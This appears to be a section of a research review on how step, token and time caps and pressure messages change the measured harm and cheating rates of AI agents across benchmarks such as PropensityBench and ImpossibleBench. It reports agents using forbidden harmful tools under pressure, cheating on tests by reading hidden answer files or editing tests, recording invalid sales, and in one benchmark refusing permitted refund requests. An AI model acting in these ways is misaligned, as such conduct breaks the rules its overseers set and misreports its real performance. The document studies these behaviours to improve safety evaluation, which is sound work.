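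All the messages in an episode apply the same kind of pressure, which can be time, money, lack of resources, threats to the agent, opportunities to gain power, or weak oversight. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model used the harmful tool, without pressure messages and with up to 12 messages about time or resources.

| Model | No messages | Time | Lack of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
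| o3 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 17.3 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 16.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 20.1 | 25.6 |
| o3-mini | 15.6 | 28.7 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 44.4 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 53.1 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 67.3 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 68.6 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 80.2 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
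| **Average** | **18.6** | **46.4** | **48.2** |

The rate rose for every model, and for Gemini 2.0 Flash it rose from 3.7% to 80.2% under time pressure. However, other things changed along with the approaching deadline. By the time a message arrived, the agent had usually already failed with the safe tool. The senders also became more senior, from automated notifications up to executives and board members. An agent with 156 turns has many more opportunities to use the harmful tool than one with 12, which can raise the rate even if its behaviour on each turn stays the same.

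The messages about time also contain more than a deadline. As the deadline moves from over six months away to under an hour, the stated harm from delay grows from less than 5% of operations to more than 95%, and the sender demands more frequent progress reports. The agent is also told it has more resources, up to 20 times the normal amount, whereas an agent approaching a harness limit has fewer left.

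Messages about scarce resources resemble a harness limit more closely, because one of their five elements is the number of tool calls left, which falls to one. But they also describe faulty memory and unreliable data, and the stated limit on calls isn't enforced, because the protocol allows up to 12 turns in every round regardless of the message.

The six kinds of pressure produced similar average rates, from 42.8% for opportunities to gain power to 49.0% for money. A deadline and an offer of more influence give an agent very different reasons to act, yet their effects were nearly the same, so much of the increase probably comes from what all the episodes share, such as the failing tool, the extra turns and the repeated demands to finish.

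The total number of harmful calls is a poor guide to what an imminent deadline adds, because most of them came early. Averaged over the models and all six kinds of pressure, 35% of harmful calls came before any pressure message and another 23% came after the first and mildest one. Claude Sonnet 4 made 30% of its harmful calls after the first message and only 0.3% after the last, although about 88% of its episodes were still running then. This decline does not prove that the strongest messages had no effect, since the scenarios that lasted that long may have been the ones in which the model was least likely to use the harmful tool.

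Sehwag and colleagues could separate these influences with material they already have. Their published baseline ends before the first message, but their scenario files include neutral messages that apply no pressure. An agent that received 12 of these would go through the same number of rounds with the same broken tool as an agent under pressure, so any difference between the two would come from the pressure in the messages.

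### Rules that conflict with the goal

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) name step budgets as a source of pressure, arguing that safety checks and the task both use steps. Suppose an agent has four steps left but needs three to book a trip and two to get the user's approval. It has to either fail the task or skip the approval. They call this tension "agentic pressure" and expect it to build as an agent's permitted options run out. Tools that keep failing, or a user who stresses urgency, can also cause it.

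The researchers' main experiment compared low-pressure versions of 1,000 tasks with high-pressure versions that added urgency, but it did not vary the number of steps. They adapted the tasks from three existing benchmarks and a set of medical consultations, and added rules that conflict with what the user wants. In one example, the user has to be in Tokyo by 9:00 and the rules forbid air travel, but the fastest train arrives five hours late.

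| Model | Rule adherence, low → high pressure | Goal success, low → high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.426 → 0.322 | 0.131 → 0.092 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.458 → 0.328 | 0.122 → 0.116 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.431 → 0.397 | 0.481 → 0.500 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.692 → 0.468 | 0.663 → 0.585 |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 → 0.545 | 0.609 → 0.690 |

Rule adherence is the share of applicable rules that the agent follows at each step, averaged over all steps. This is different from a harm rate. An agent that breaks one of ten rules at every step scores 0.9 for adherence, even though every episode contains a violation. GPT-4o's drop in adherence from 0.711 to 0.545 therefore does not show how many more episodes contained an unsafe action.

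Jiang and Tang conclude that agents give up safety to succeed. GPT-4o fits that description, because it reached its goal more often under high pressure. But goal success fell for three of the five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest drop in adherence. The high-pressure tasks may simply have been harder for those models.

To check whether perceived pressure was responsible, the researchers split the agent into two model calls. The first condensed the user's request and any error messages into a neutral summary, and the second planned the next action from that summary alone. This reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in adherence from 0.224 to 0.125, but GPT-4o's only from 0.166 to 0.146. Most of GPT-4o's drop remained without the urgent language, which suggests that the conflict between rule and goal mattered more for that model. The paper also describes a version of the Tokyo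 task without urgency, in which the agent refused to book a flight, but this is a single transcript and can't measure the effect of urgency.

In a preliminary test more relevant to episode length, the researchers extended travel-planning episodes from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50 and gave the agents no feedback. Adherence fell, as it did when tools returned random errors. The agents in the longer episodes had more steps than usual, so a shortage of steps cannot explain the drop. They may have lost track of the rules as the history grew. Many of the rules also concerned the quality of the plan, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. If anything, the result suggests that a generous harness limit can lower adherence too.

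### Pressure that changed little

Ozer and Nti registered their main hypotheses before testing coding agents on tasks whose tests contradict the specification. Five models worked on 20 tasks under three conditions: no pressure, a history of repeated failure, and a threat of shutdown. In half of the 600 episodes, the instructions also said that a human auditor would review every file change.

The odds of cheating were 1.76 times as high under pressure, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 3.07 and a p-value of 0.046. Testing four hypotheses raised the chance of a false positive, and after the researchers corrected for this, the p-value was 0.093, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The planned test therefore did not establish an effect, but the confidence interval ranges from almost no increase to a tripling of the odds.

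Among the three models that cheated at all, the cheating rate was 68% without pressure, 86% with a history of repeated failure, and 67% with a threat of shutdown. Ozer and Nti had not planned this comparison, so it needs replication. Pressure made no difference to some models. The two Claude models never cheated, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, which the researchers added later, cheated in all 120 of its episodes.

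None of the coding agents faced a deadline. Time pressure appeared only in the written dilemmas, where the odds of a shortcut rose by 40% per level. That figure is a trend across the whole scale, so it does not isolate the effect of time pressure.

Pressure mattered much less than whether the instructions said that the specification took priority over the tests. When they did, the five models that had cheated before cheated in none of 100 episodes without pressure and none of 100 with a history of repeated failure.

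Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, also found that pressure had little effect. They had agents play word games and puzzles with planted ways to cheat, such as a file containing the answer. At the lowest stress level, they only instructed the agent to win. At the next, they promised a reward for winning, threatened punishment for losing, and urged the agent to win in few turns. At the highest, they added that another model would replace the agent if it lost or played too slowly.

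Cheating rates barely differed between the three stress levels, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated less under higher stress. But each model played only 30 games at each level. For a model that cheats in about half its games, a difference between two levels would have to be about 25 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect in any one model. Across all five models together, it should still have detected an average increase as large as the one in *PropensityBench*.

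### Fewer guesses and less thinking

Another of Roth and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a harness limit. In Wordle, a player tries to find a secret five-letter word and gets feedback after each guess. The researchers made the game harder by cutting the guesses allowed from six to as few as two. They made two other puzzles harder by adding disks to one and shuffling the tiles more in the other. Cheating increased with difficulty for most models and games.

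Looking through files did not use up guesses, so allowing fewer guesses made honest success less likely without making cheating harder. A workaround then becomes the better choice for an agent that compares its chances. In one transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro began exploring system files because "a direct deduction seems unlikely with only one guess remaining".

The number of guesses is a rule of the game, though, and the agent could keep using its other tools after the guesses ran low. Puzzles with more disks or more shuffling followed a similar pattern without a reduced allowance. A low chance of honest success may therefore be enough to increase cheating, whether the cause is a tight limit or a hard task. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), agents also cheated more on longer chains of tasks and on harder tasks, and some models that never cheated on the standard tasks did so on harder versions.

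A harness limit on steps could also make cheating harder, because searching for a shortcut takes steps. Roth and colleagues hid the Wordle answer in increasingly obscure places and found that agents cheated less as a result. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 cheated in every game when the instructions gave the file's location and in none when they had to look for it. A tight limit might stop agents like these before they find a workaround.

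How much a model is allowed to reason also matters. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested six models in eight settings that reward unintended behaviour. In one, a sales agent on the last day of the quarter can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The researchers compared budgets of about 2,500 and 16,000 reasoning tokens for three of the models, and the provider's "low" and "high" reasoning settings for the other three.

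All six models exploited such opportunities more often with the larger budget, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The direction of the effect also varied between settings. With more reasoning, the Claude models recorded fewer invalid sales, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded more. Both Claude models had their highest overall rate, or tied for it, when they did not reason.

In this comparison of token limits, the tighter limit produced slightly less exploitation on average. However, the limit restricts how much a model can think before it acts, and does not lead the model to believe that it is running out of time for the task. A model with more room to think may be better at noticing an exploit. Under Jarne Ornia and colleagues' theory, better planners should likewise find risky options more often. A cap on an agent's total tokens could both reduce exploitation, by leaving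 less room to work out a shortcut, and increase it, by lowering the chance of finishing honestly.

### Letting the agent stop

An agent under pressure may also behave better if it can report a problem or stop. In ImpossibleBench, the option to flag a faulty task for a human greatly reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave agents three attempts at coding tasks in which one test expects the wrong output, and let them "bail out" without submitting code. The option to bail out substantially reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

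An option to stop may work less well if stopping does not end the pressure. In *PropensityBench*, GPT-4o gave up on the task in about half the rounds but still used the harmful tool in 46% of scenarios overall. Each time it gave up, another message asked it to finish. Testers who offer this option should therefore make sure the harness ends the episode when the agent stops.

Telling an agent that someone is watching has less consistent effects. Ozer and Nti's note about a human auditor cut GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating rate from 97% to 75% and Kimi K3's from 95% to 43%, but barely changed the rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus. The note did not permit agents to leave the task unfinished, so they still had to choose between passing the tests and following the specification.

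### Why the results disagree

Impossible tasks help explain why so many agents broke rules, but not why pressure had a large effect in some experiments and a small one in others. Agents had no honest way to succeed in either *PropensityBench* or Ozer and Nti's coding tasks. The experiments differed more in how they applied pressure. In *PropensityBench* the agent could run into the same errors round after round, while Roth and colleagues put their stress prompts at the start of games that the agent could still win. This difference, together with the increase that Ozer and Nti found after repeated failure, makes failure a more likely explanation than the deadline itself.

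The timing of a message may matter as much as its content. Ozer and Nti asked models to choose between smaller sums of money now and larger ones later, to measure their impatience. A sentence about being under pressure raised this measure 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold when it followed the model's first set of answers. The researchers think models take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Every pressure message in *PropensityBench* arrives after the agent has responded to the task, so some of the messages' effect could have the same cause. A step counter also appears during the task, but it does not repeat the request or criticise the agent.

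Threats could even make agents more careful by making the situation look like a test. Ozer and Nti suggest this as a reason their shutdown threat had no effect. It could also explain why two models cheated less under Roth and colleagues' stress prompts, but neither study establishes that the models recognised a test.

Ambiguous instructions account for much of the cheating in the coding tasks. The instructions told agents to follow the specification but also said their work would be accepted only if it passed all the tests. The cheating stopped after a sentence was added saying which took priority. The standard Wordle prompt that Roth and colleagues used was also ambiguous, because it did not forbid reading other files. When they explicitly prohibited hacks, agents cheated less but did not stop entirely.

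The instructions in *PropensityBench* clearly prohibited the harmful tool, so ambiguity cannot explain its results. When asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average. Some models responded more to the tool's name than to the warnings. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name and left the warnings in place, o4-mini's overall rate of using it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The pressure messages had raised that rate only from 7.8% to 15.8%. In Jiang and Tang's experiment, repeating the rules prominently did not help GPT-4o either. Its adherence under high pressure was 0.511 with the reminders and 0.545 without them.

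The age of the models may be part of the explanation. The experiments with the largest effects used models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas Ozer and Nti used models from 2026. Newer models may be better at following a clear rule under pressure, but they are not reliably honest when the rule is unclear, as in the 120 episodes where Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated. Training that improves reasoning can also make models less safe. In four pairs of open models, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found exploitation rates 32% to 170% higher after such training. The older and newer models faced different tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to age. Running *PropensityBench* on the models that Ozer and Nti tested, with the neutral messages as a control, would help to measure the effect of age.

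## How a cap changes a measured harm rate without changing behaviour

In the login task, an agent that would delete accounts from the live database at step 40 counts as safe under a cap of 25 steps and unsafe under a cap of 50. The results differ because the higher cap gives the agent more exposure, meaning more steps in which it could commit an unsafe action.

### Risk per step

Let h be the chance that an agent commits its first unsafe action at a given step, if it has not committed one before. If h is the same at every step, the agent gets through n steps safely with probability (1 − h)ⁿ, so

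harm rate = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1% risk of causing harm at each step, a cap of 25 steps gives a harm rate of 22.2%, a cap of 50 gives 39.5% and a cap of 150 gives 77.9%. Two testers who used the smallest and largest caps could easily conclude they had tested very different agents.

All of these figures are correct. If a company's product also stops the agent after 25 steps without warning, the company needs the 22.2% figure. It would be a mistake to apply that figure to a product in which the same agent runs for 150 steps.

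Real risk varies from step to step, and many steps offer no chance to do harm. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) therefore counts safety-critical opportunities instead of steps. If the agent touches the live database in only five of its 25 steps, n is 5. If the risk at each opportunity is at least h, the formula gives a lower bound on the harm rate.

### Episodes that finish early

The formula assumes that every episode runs until the cap, but an agent that submits its work at step 12 cannot delete anything at step 40. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, treats completing the task, stopping safely and acting unsafely as competing outcomes. Only the first unsafe action matters for a harm rate, so the model can treat that action as the end of the episode. If e is the chance of an unsafe action at each step and t is the total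 chance that the episode ends at that step in any of these ways, then

harm rate = (e ÷ t) × [1 − (1 − t)ⁿ]

The table compares an agent that never finishes early with one that has a 4% chance of finishing at each step. Both have a 1% risk of an unsafe action per step.

| Cap | Never finishes early | 4% chance of finishing per step |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 22.2% | 14.5% |
| 50 steps | 39.5% | 18.5% |
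| 150 steps | 77.9% | 20.0% |

In the right-hand column, the harm rate cannot exceed 20%, because one in five endings is an unsafe action. Raising the cap from 50 to 150 makes little difference because few episodes reach 50. A cap therefore distorts the comparison most for agents that work slowly or get stuck.

One of Bouke's examples shows how a short cap can make a slow agent look safer than it is. Two agents are each as likely to finish as to act unsafely, so without a cap both would have a harm rate of 50%. The slower agent has a 1% chance of each outcome per attempt, and its harm rate after ten attempts is 9.2%. The faster agent has a 10% chance of each, and its harm rate after ten attempts is 44.6%.

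A harm rate can also level off because only some tasks are dangerous. The right-hand column would look the same if no agent finished early but only one task in five offered any chance to do harm, with a risk of 5% per step on those tasks. A tester can tell these explanations apart by measuring the risk per step among episodes that are still running and still safe. This risk stays at 1% if agents are finishing, but starts at 1% and falls if only some tasks are dangerous, because the dangerous tasks drop out of the safe group first.

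Measured harm rates also rise more slowly than the simple formula predicts. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents twice on the same 180 scenarios, limiting a simulated attacker first to four turns and then to ten. The share of unsafe episodes rose from 43.3% to 49.4%. With a constant risk per turn and no early endings, it would have risen to about 76%. The rise may have been smaller because conversations could end early and some scenarios were probably much more dangerous than others. In the category for errors that build up over many steps, the share rose more, from 62.9% to 80.0%.

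*BLINDSPOT* (2026) found larger increases when it extended conversations from one turn to their full length. The unsafe rate rose from 5% to 22% for GPT-4o, from 12% to 41% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 18% to 58% for Mistral Large 3. Repeated chances to act unsafely explain only part of the increase. When the simulated user could not see the agent's previous reply, GPT-4o's rate over the full conversation was 11% instead of 22%. So later turns can be riskier because the user has adapted to the agent's replies, even if the agent isn't short of turns.

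### How truncation can hide pressure

Now suppose the tester announces the cap of 25 steps, and the agent's risk rises from 1% to 5% in the last five. If no episode finishes early, the harm rate is

1 − 0.99²⁰ × 0.95⁵ = 36.7%

Under the tighter cap, pressure raises the harm rate from 22.2% to 36.7%. This is still below the 39.5% for an agent under no pressure with a cap of 50, so a tester who compared only these two rates would conclude that the tighter limit had made the agent slightly safer.

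A lower cap is less likely to hide the effect of pressure when agents can finish early, because few episodes last long enough to use the extra steps that a higher cap allows. If the agent also has a 4% chance of finishing at each step, the harm rate is 20.3% with pressure and a cap of 25 steps, compared with 18.5% with no pressure and a cap of 50.

An announced cap might also make agents finish sooner. If the chance of finishing at each step rises from 4% to 9% and the risk of harm at each step stays at 1%, the harm rate with a cap of 25 steps falls from 14.5% to 9.3%. The agent has changed its behaviour, but it is no more careful at any given step.

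For people who use a cap as a safety measure, Bouke derives the largest cap that keeps the harm rate below a chosen level. If an agent has a 1% risk of causing harm and a 4% chance of finishing at each step, a cap of 13 steps keeps the harm rate below 10%. Bouke warns that this result does not hold if the risk depends on the remaining budget. If the agent knows about the 13-step cap and its risk rises to 5% at each of the last five steps, the harm rate is 20.6%.

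### An experiment with step and token caps

In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) varied caps directly, but they counted correct answers and checking behaviour rather than unsafe actions. Their agents solved arithmetic word problems with a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. The instructions did not mention that the calculator might be wrong.

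They ran two models, nemotron-3-ultra and gpt-oss-120b, on 30 problems with every combination of a step cap (25, 50 or 150) and a cap on tokens per turn (1,024 or 4,096). They repeated all six combinations with three seeds, numbers that fix the sequence of random calculator faults for each problem.

The researchers compared each combination with a baseline of 50 steps and 1,024 tokens using McNemar's test, which pairs runs on the same problem with the same seed and uses only the pairs in which one run succeeded and the other failed. The caps made no detectable difference to gpt-oss-120b, which solved 27 to 29 problems every time. Nemotron solved between 21 and 28. Only one of its five comparisons fell below the usual threshold of 0.05, and its p-value of 0.039 was above the threshold of 0.01 that corrects for making five comparisons.

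Across its 18 runs through the problem set, nemotron failed to solve a problem 71 times. In 59 of these cases it hit a limit or stopped without answering, rather than giving a wrong answer. Looser step caps did not solve this, with 19 such cases at a cap of 25 steps, 23 at 50 and 17 at 150. Some agents were repeating calculator calls in a loop, so more steps led to more repetitions and no answer.

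In a larger set of 1,000 episodes, nemotron was correct in 83.1% overall but in 95.3% of those that produced an answer. Unfinished episodes make an agent look less capable when they are scored as wrong, but they make it look safer in a safety test. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agent safety and found that 79 did not distinguish running out of budget from failing.

Two extra seeds removed most of the apparent benefit of the larger token cap. Averaged over all three seeds, nemotron solved 25 problems at the baseline and 26 with the larger cap. With the original seed alone, it solved 21 at the baseline and 27 with the larger cap, but it also solved 27 at the baseline with each of the other two seeds. The later runs used a different computing cluster, which may also have reduced the number of unfinished episodes.

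An appendix gives more detailed counts for the original seed. The table shows nemotron's results with 1,024 tokens per turn. In a quiet replacement, the agent used the right value instead of the calculator's wrong one without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error.

| Step cap | Calculator calls | Wrong results | Episodes with a repeated check | Episodes with a quiet replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
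| 25 | 874 | 131 | 11 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| 50 | 1,148 | 174 | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| 150 | 1,635 | 237 | 10 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

The number of wrong results nearly doubled, although the calculator's failure rate stayed at about 15% of calls. The number of episodes with each behaviour barely changed, probably because most of the extra calls came from a few agents stuck in loops. A looser cap can therefore greatly increase the total number of unsafe actions in a study while leaving the harm rate almost unchanged.

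With a cap of 4,096 tokens per turn, nemotron made 3,524 to 4,401 calls. The agents quietly replaced wrong results in 21 to 24 episodes and repeated checks in 6 to 9. They had several times as many wrong results to replace as under the smaller cap, so these counts cannot establish that the larger cap changed how they treated each one.

Adeniji and colleagues also found that differences in exposure to faults can exaggerate their effect. Nemotron's accuracy was about 26 percentage points lower in episodes with a wrong calculator result than in episodes without one. But an agent that is already struggling makes more calls and so receives more wrong results. The gap was 8.4 points when the researchers compared episodes only by whether the first call had failed, which is decided by chance before the episodes diverge. A difficult task can likewise cause both longer episodes and more unsafe actions,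 so a tester who finds the two together has to consider that explanation.

### Caps, task length and new opportunities

*EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on series of questions that require finding scientific papers and reading their figures, with a cap of 5, 10 or 15 tool calls. When the cap rose from 5 to 10, success increased and failures caused by the cap dropped sharply. Success then levelled off, and most of the remaining failures evidently had other causes. A tight cap has a large effect here partly because an episode counts as successful only if every answer in the series is correct.

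A harm rate need not level off at the same cap as success. Agents that use an eleventh call have not yet found an answer, and they may be more likely than the others to try a workaround. A tester who sets the cap where success stops improving could miss these cases.

Longer work can also give an agent new kinds of opportunity to cheat. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* links up to seven tasks into a chain in which later tasks depend on earlier results. Cheating was rare in chains of one or two tasks, increased moderately up to four, rose sharply at five, then levelled off or fell slightly. If the risk per task were constant, cheating would have risen steadily with chain length.

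Kunvar Thaman, who wrote the benchmark, attributes the jump to the fifth task, the first whose result the agent cannot check. In the data chain, for example, the fifth task is to report how well a model performs on data the agent cannot see. A cap that usually stops agents during the fourth task would remove this opportunity. The explanation fits all four types of chain, but each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

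The benchmark's harder tasks involve more data and tighter time and memory budgets, and a typical honest solution takes 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks. If the risk of cheating per call stayed the same, almost doubling the number of calls would almost double a low cheating rate. The last column estimates the effect of the extra calls alone by applying the constant-risk formula to the rates on the standard tasks.

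| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks | Predicted from extra calls alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Extra exposure could account for the whole increase in the models that cheated most, but not in GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be statistically reliable on its own. The calculation is rough because the call counts are medians for successful honest solutions, and cheating often shortens an episode. For example, o3 once copied the answers from a hidden file in two calls, while an honest solution takes about eight. Still, the higher cheating rates on the harder tasks are not by themselves evidence that tighter budgets put agents under pressure.

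### Cutting saved logs at an earlier step

A tester can apply a tighter step cap to saved logs, much as *CheckerBench* applied time limits after its runs. The tester notes the step of each episode's first unsafe action, then counts only those that happened by the new cap, say step 25. If PropensityBench had stopped just before the second of its twelve pressure messages, it would have recorded 58% of the harmful calls.

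*SceneActBench* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how performance scores change with the cap. Its agents edit 3D scenes to match images, and it scored saved versions of their work at caps from 10 to 150 steps. The overall score, out of 100, rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points between the smallest and largest cap, depending on the model. The ranking of the models also changed, so the choice of cap partly determined which model looked best. Scores rose by 51.3 points on average for working out where a camera stood, but changed by between −3.0 and +6.1 points for animating an object's moving parts.

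Cutting logs off at the same turn can also make an unequal comparison fairer. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), GLM-4-9B had 30 turns for customer service tasks and the other models had 15. When the researchers counted only what GLM-4-9B had achieved by turn 15, its success on airline tasks dropped by 4% to 11%, so part of its advantage had come from the extra turns.

This method recovers the effect of truncation exactly if the agent neither knows about the limit nor suspects it. It also avoids the variation between runs that complicated Adeniji and colleagues' experiment, because it compares each episode with a truncated version of itself. When the limit is announced, the most important information is what the agent would have done had it known about the shorter cap, and the logs don't contain it.

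In the running example, an agent that expects 50 steps has a 1% risk of causing harm at each step until the last five, when the risk rises. Cutting its logs at step 25 gives a harm rate of 22.2%. If the tester had announced a cap of 25 steps and run the agent again, the rate would have been 36.7%. The tester also cannot tell from the cut logs whether the agent, knowing about the cap, would have planned a shorter solution from the start or stopped to report unfinished work.

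Bouke makes the same distinction in general terms. A harm rate measured at one cap is valid for that cap whether or not the agent knows its budget, but if knowing the budget changes the risk, the rate does not apply to other caps. Of the 102 evaluations, 90 do not state whether the agent was told its budget, so a reader usually cannot tell whether cutting their logs short would give a reliable harm rate for a lower cap.

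A log ends where the cap stopped the episode, so testers who want to know what agents do with more time have to run them again, as Buchanan and colleagues did with Terminal-Bench. It is therefore better to set a generous cap and cut the logs later than to start with a tight one.

### Separating truncation from pressure

A tester can measure both effects by varying the enforced cap and the announced cap independently. The tester tells some agents they have 25 steps and others they have 50. Within each group, the harness stops a random half after 25 steps and the rest after 50. The table gives the harm rates if the risk is 1% per step, rises to 5% in the last five steps before the announced cap, and returns to 1% if the agent finds it can continue.

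| | Announced cap of 25 | Announced cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforced cap of 25** | 36.7% | 22.2% |
| **Enforced cap of 50** | 50.8% | 50.8% |

The agents in the top row all had 25 steps, so the differences between them show the effect of pressure. Differences within the right-hand column show the effect of the enforced cap, because those agents all expected 50 steps. In the bottom row, pressure raised the risk in both groups but at different times, so their totals are identical. Only a step-by-step comparison would show that one group became riskier in steps 21 to 25 and the other in steps 46 to 50.

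An agent that is told it has 25 steps can detect at step 26 that the announcement was false. Its behaviour after that is hard to interpret, so the test for pressure should use only the first 25 steps. The enforced cap makes no difference during those steps, so the tester can combine both rows. A tester with a small budget could run only the bottom row, which has no enforced cap, and cut its logs at step 25 to fill in the top row.

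The risk at a step is the share of episodes that have an unsafe action there, among those that reached the step without one. If 80 episodes reach step 21 safely and four of them have an unsafe action there, the risk at step 21 is 5%. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a regression on this kind of risk to study when agents claim a reward too early. The regression estimates a baseline risk for each step and how much each experimental condition shifts it. To detect pressure near a limit, a tester would also have to let the effect of announcing the limit vary by step. Otherwise, a large increase in the last five steps would be averaged over all 25.

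These comparisons are cleanest when the cap falls at a fixed step. Under a token cap, agents that write more per step run out after fewer steps. If those agents are also more likely to act unsafely, the ones still running at step 21 will look safer than the group did at the start. A step also has to mean the same thing throughout. Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5 in their own harness and in Claude Code with the same step limits, and it scored 39.5 in one and 34.6 in the other. The two harnesses package actions differently, so the same number of steps could contain different numbers of actions.

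### How many episodes the test needs

For two groups of equal size, an approximate formula gives the number of episodes needed in each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

episodes per group = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected harm rates. For rates of 22.2% and 36.7%, the required sample size is about 150 per group, or 300 in total. If pressure raises the risk in the last five steps only from 1% to 2%, the harm rate rises from 22.2% to 26.1%, and the required sample size is about 1,900 per group.

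Looking only at steps 21 to 25 makes the test more efficient, because the first 20 steps add unsafe actions unrelated to pressure. About 82% of episodes reach step 21 safely. Among these, the chance of an unsafe action in the last five steps is 4.9% without pressure and 22.6% if pressure raises the per-step risk to 5%, so the tester needs to start only about 70 episodes per group. If the per-step risk rises only to 2%, the number needed falls from 1,900 to about 580.

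Early finishing removes much of this advantage. If agents have a 4% chance of finishing at each step, only 36% of episodes are still running and safe at step 21. The tester then has to start about 170 episodes per group to detect the rise to 5%. The tester should choose the steps before looking at the results, because picking the five with the largest difference afterwards would produce false positives.

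The narrower comparison can also mislead if an announced cap of 25 leads agents to finish easy tasks sooner, because the episodes that reach step 21 in that group will then include more hard tasks than those in the other group. A higher harm rate in those episodes could come from the harder tasks rather than from pressure. The tester should therefore also report the harm rate over the first 25 steps across all episodes that started, because random assignment keeps that comparison fair.

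## How different limits make harm rates incomparable

Published studies set different limits and count unfinished episodes differently, so their harm rates can differ even when the agents behave the same way.

### The limits in six benchmarks

The table below includes ImpossibleBench, whose tests agents can pass only by cheating, and PropensityBench, whose safe tool never works. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents programming problems in a folder where they could also edit the test cases and testing script. *BAITBENCH* has agents predict values from data with a planted shortcut that raises the visible score but fails on new data.

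In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer tries to talk a shop's assistant into breaking the shop's policy. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, which gives agents jobs such as managing a portfolio or setting wages and checks whether they break rules to meet their targets.

| Benchmark | Steps | Reasoning tokens | Time | Does the agent know the limit? | How an episode counts if a limit ends it |
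|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues | 10, 25 or 50 turns, with up to 10 submissions | 4,096 for some models | — | Setup does not say | As clean, unless the work passes the tests |
| PropensityBench | Up to 156 turns | — | — | Some messages give a number of calls left that the harness does not enforce | As safe, unless the agent has used the harmful tool |
| EvilGenie, Gabor and colleagues | — | 32,000 for some models | 10 minutes | Setup does not say | Judges assess the final files |
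| *BAITBENCH* | — | — | A time budget, but the main text omits its length | It can check a timer | Judges assess the final solution |
| TACT-Bench, Hashemi Rad and colleagues | 50, 100 or 200 steps | — | — | Setup does not say | As a failure, if a permitted request is unfinished |
| EconSafeBench, Ling and colleagues | 30 periods in one part | — | — | Setup does not say | Drops out, if the agent has taken no action |

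A dash means the table has no figure, though a limit may still exist. The papers mostly do not discuss truncated episodes separately, so the last column is inferred from each benchmark's scoring rule. Zhong and colleagues do not report how many episodes reached their caps, so readers cannot tell how much the caps lowered the cheating rate.

Even benchmarks that tell agents about time give them different information. The PostTrainBench instructions, which *BAITBENCH* reproduces, state the number of hours and provide a timer. *BAITBENCH*'s own instructions provide a timer but not the total, and they tell the agent never to stop until a human interrupts it. A *BAITBENCH* agent that doesn't check the timer can't know how much time it has.

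### One unfinished episode, three scores

Suppose a tester runs 100 episodes. The agent acts unsafely in 20, finishes safely in 60 and reaches the cap in the other 20 before it has taken any action that counts either way. A tighter cap leaves 10 unsafe episodes, 50 safe ones and 40 unfinished ones. The harm rate depends on how the tester counts the unfinished episodes:

| Unfinished episodes | Looser cap | Tighter cap |
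|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 20% | 10% |
| Count as failures | 40% | 50% |
| Drop out of the total | 25% | 16.7% |

The tighter cap halves the rate under the first rule and raises it under the second, with no difference in the agent's behaviour.

In TACT-Bench, a customer whose manipulation has failed asks for something the policy allows, such as a refund to an existing gift card. If the assistant refuses this too, Hashemi Rad and colleagues count the episode as a failure because the assistant denied a permitted request. Their failure rate is therefore broader than a harm rate, and a reader who wants to count only forbidden actions needs the breakdown in their appendix.

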